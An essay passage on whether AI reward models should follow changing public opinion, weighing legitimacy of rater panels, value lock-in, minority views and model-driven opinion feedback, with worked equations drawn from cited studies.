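If raters only extend the designers' judgement, a few unelected people decide how a widely used system treats contested questions. Coyne sees a risk of elitism and paternalism in this, and argues that high-impact decisions are more legitimate when they rest on a broader, representative body. The best reply is that everyone knows whom to blame for harm when a company decides for itself. A company that credits "the public" but drops raters who disagree with its own staff shifts the blame while keeping control. This is a strong objection to pretended representation, but a much weaker one to genuine representation.

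A second argument is that norms change and a model that doesn't change with them holds people back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put this into mathematics. In their simulation, each person has an AI assistant that learns the person's values at rate $\lambda$ and pulls the person back toward those learned values with strength $\alpha$. The person also learns from their surroundings at rate $w$. If the values best suited to those surroundings move at a constant speed $v$, the person ends up trailing behind by

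$$\text{lag}=\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$$

With the study's default values of $\lambda=0.1$ and $w=0.05$, the lag is $20v$ if the assistant exerts no pull and $40v$ at the default pull of $\alpha=0.1$. In this model, then, an assistant's outdated picture of someone's values doubles the lag. An assistant that learns five times as fast cuts the lag to $24v$, which removes most of the increase.

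The result depends on the assumption that there is a best set of values and that people, left alone, move toward it. If opinion were moving toward something worse, the same lag would protect people. Tomašev and colleagues make no claim about which values are right, and they note that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. Their equation therefore gives a reason to update a model when opinion changes for the better, but we can't use it to tell whether a change is for the better.

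Old labels also preserve the mistakes of their time. *ProgressGym* (2024) warns that RLHF absorbs the biases and moral blind spots of its time, and that AI systems could lock them in. It cites the abolition of slavery as an example of the moral progress that has historically prevented such lock-in. A reward model trained only on labels from a society that accepted slavery would keep rewarding answers that defended it.

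Abolitionists were right before most people agreed with them, and a scoring system that followed opinion would have marked their arguments down until opinion changed. *ProgressGym* separates the task of tracking values as they change from that of anticipating moral progress, and adds a third task of regulating the feedback between human and AI values. Anticipating progress is much harder than tracking change because it requires a standard of improvement other than popularity.

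### The case against

Public opinion can be wrong, and using knowledgeable raters only partly solves this. Suppose that support for assisted dying rises because many people wrongly believe that doctors have no other way to relieve severe pain. Even a perfectly representative panel would then decide from a false premise. One remedy is to let the panel hear evidence before it votes. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts bind us both because they tend to be correct and because the jurors are randomly selected. Such a panel might well disagree with the polls, so following it would no longer mean following prevailing opinion.

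Raters may also report a popular view that they don't hold, for instance because their pay depends on agreement. The resulting shift in scores is neither evidence of what they think nor a decision by the public. This is a reason for developers to collect ratings privately and stop tying pay to agreement, but not a reason to ignore sincere changes of opinion.

The loss of minority views is a more serious objection, especially because training on pooled choices can give a majority more than its proportional weight. In a calculation by Tomašev and colleagues, two groups live in circumstances that suit opposite values, +1 and −1 on a scale. As social influence grows relative to what people learn from their own circumstances, both groups move toward 0, which suits neither.

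A developer could respond by keeping the full range of opinions and how common each is, rather than only the majority view, and by training the model to present several views. This works for an essay question but not for a choice between answering and refusing. Ignoring changes in opinion is not a safeguard either, because a frozen reward model preserves the views of an old majority. Tomašev and colleagues also find that values set centrally by a developer reduce differences between groups, even if people have little influence on one another.

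Finally, models can shape the opinion by which raters later score them. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. Let $a$ be the pass-through from public support to raters' choices, $m$ the change in the model's outputs for each point of change in those choices, and $k$ the change in public support for each point of change in outputs. If each effect is proportional, an outside event that moves support by $\Delta$ points eventually moves it by

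$$\frac{\Delta}{1-amk}$$

With invented values of $a=0.3$, $m=7$ and $k=0.1$, a 10-point rise grows to 12.7 points. If people are three times as easily influenced, it grows to 27 points, 17 of them caused by the model. At $amk=1$ or above, support would keep growing until the proportions no longer held, perhaps because nearly everyone agreed. A shared model that developers keep retraining on current opinion speeds up change, whereas each assistant in the simulation slows it by pulling its user toward the past.

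Influence isn't always bad, and teachers and newspapers shape opinion too. Tomašev and colleagues cite Costello and colleagues (2024), who found that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Freezing the reward model wouldn't end the influence, because the language model would keep expressing the same views to users.

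A developer can measure how much of a change in opinion the model caused. For example, it could randomly give some users a version that takes no side on assisted dying and poll both groups a few months later. If support were 5 points higher among users of the ordinary model, those 5 points would be a poor reason to retrain it further in the same direction.
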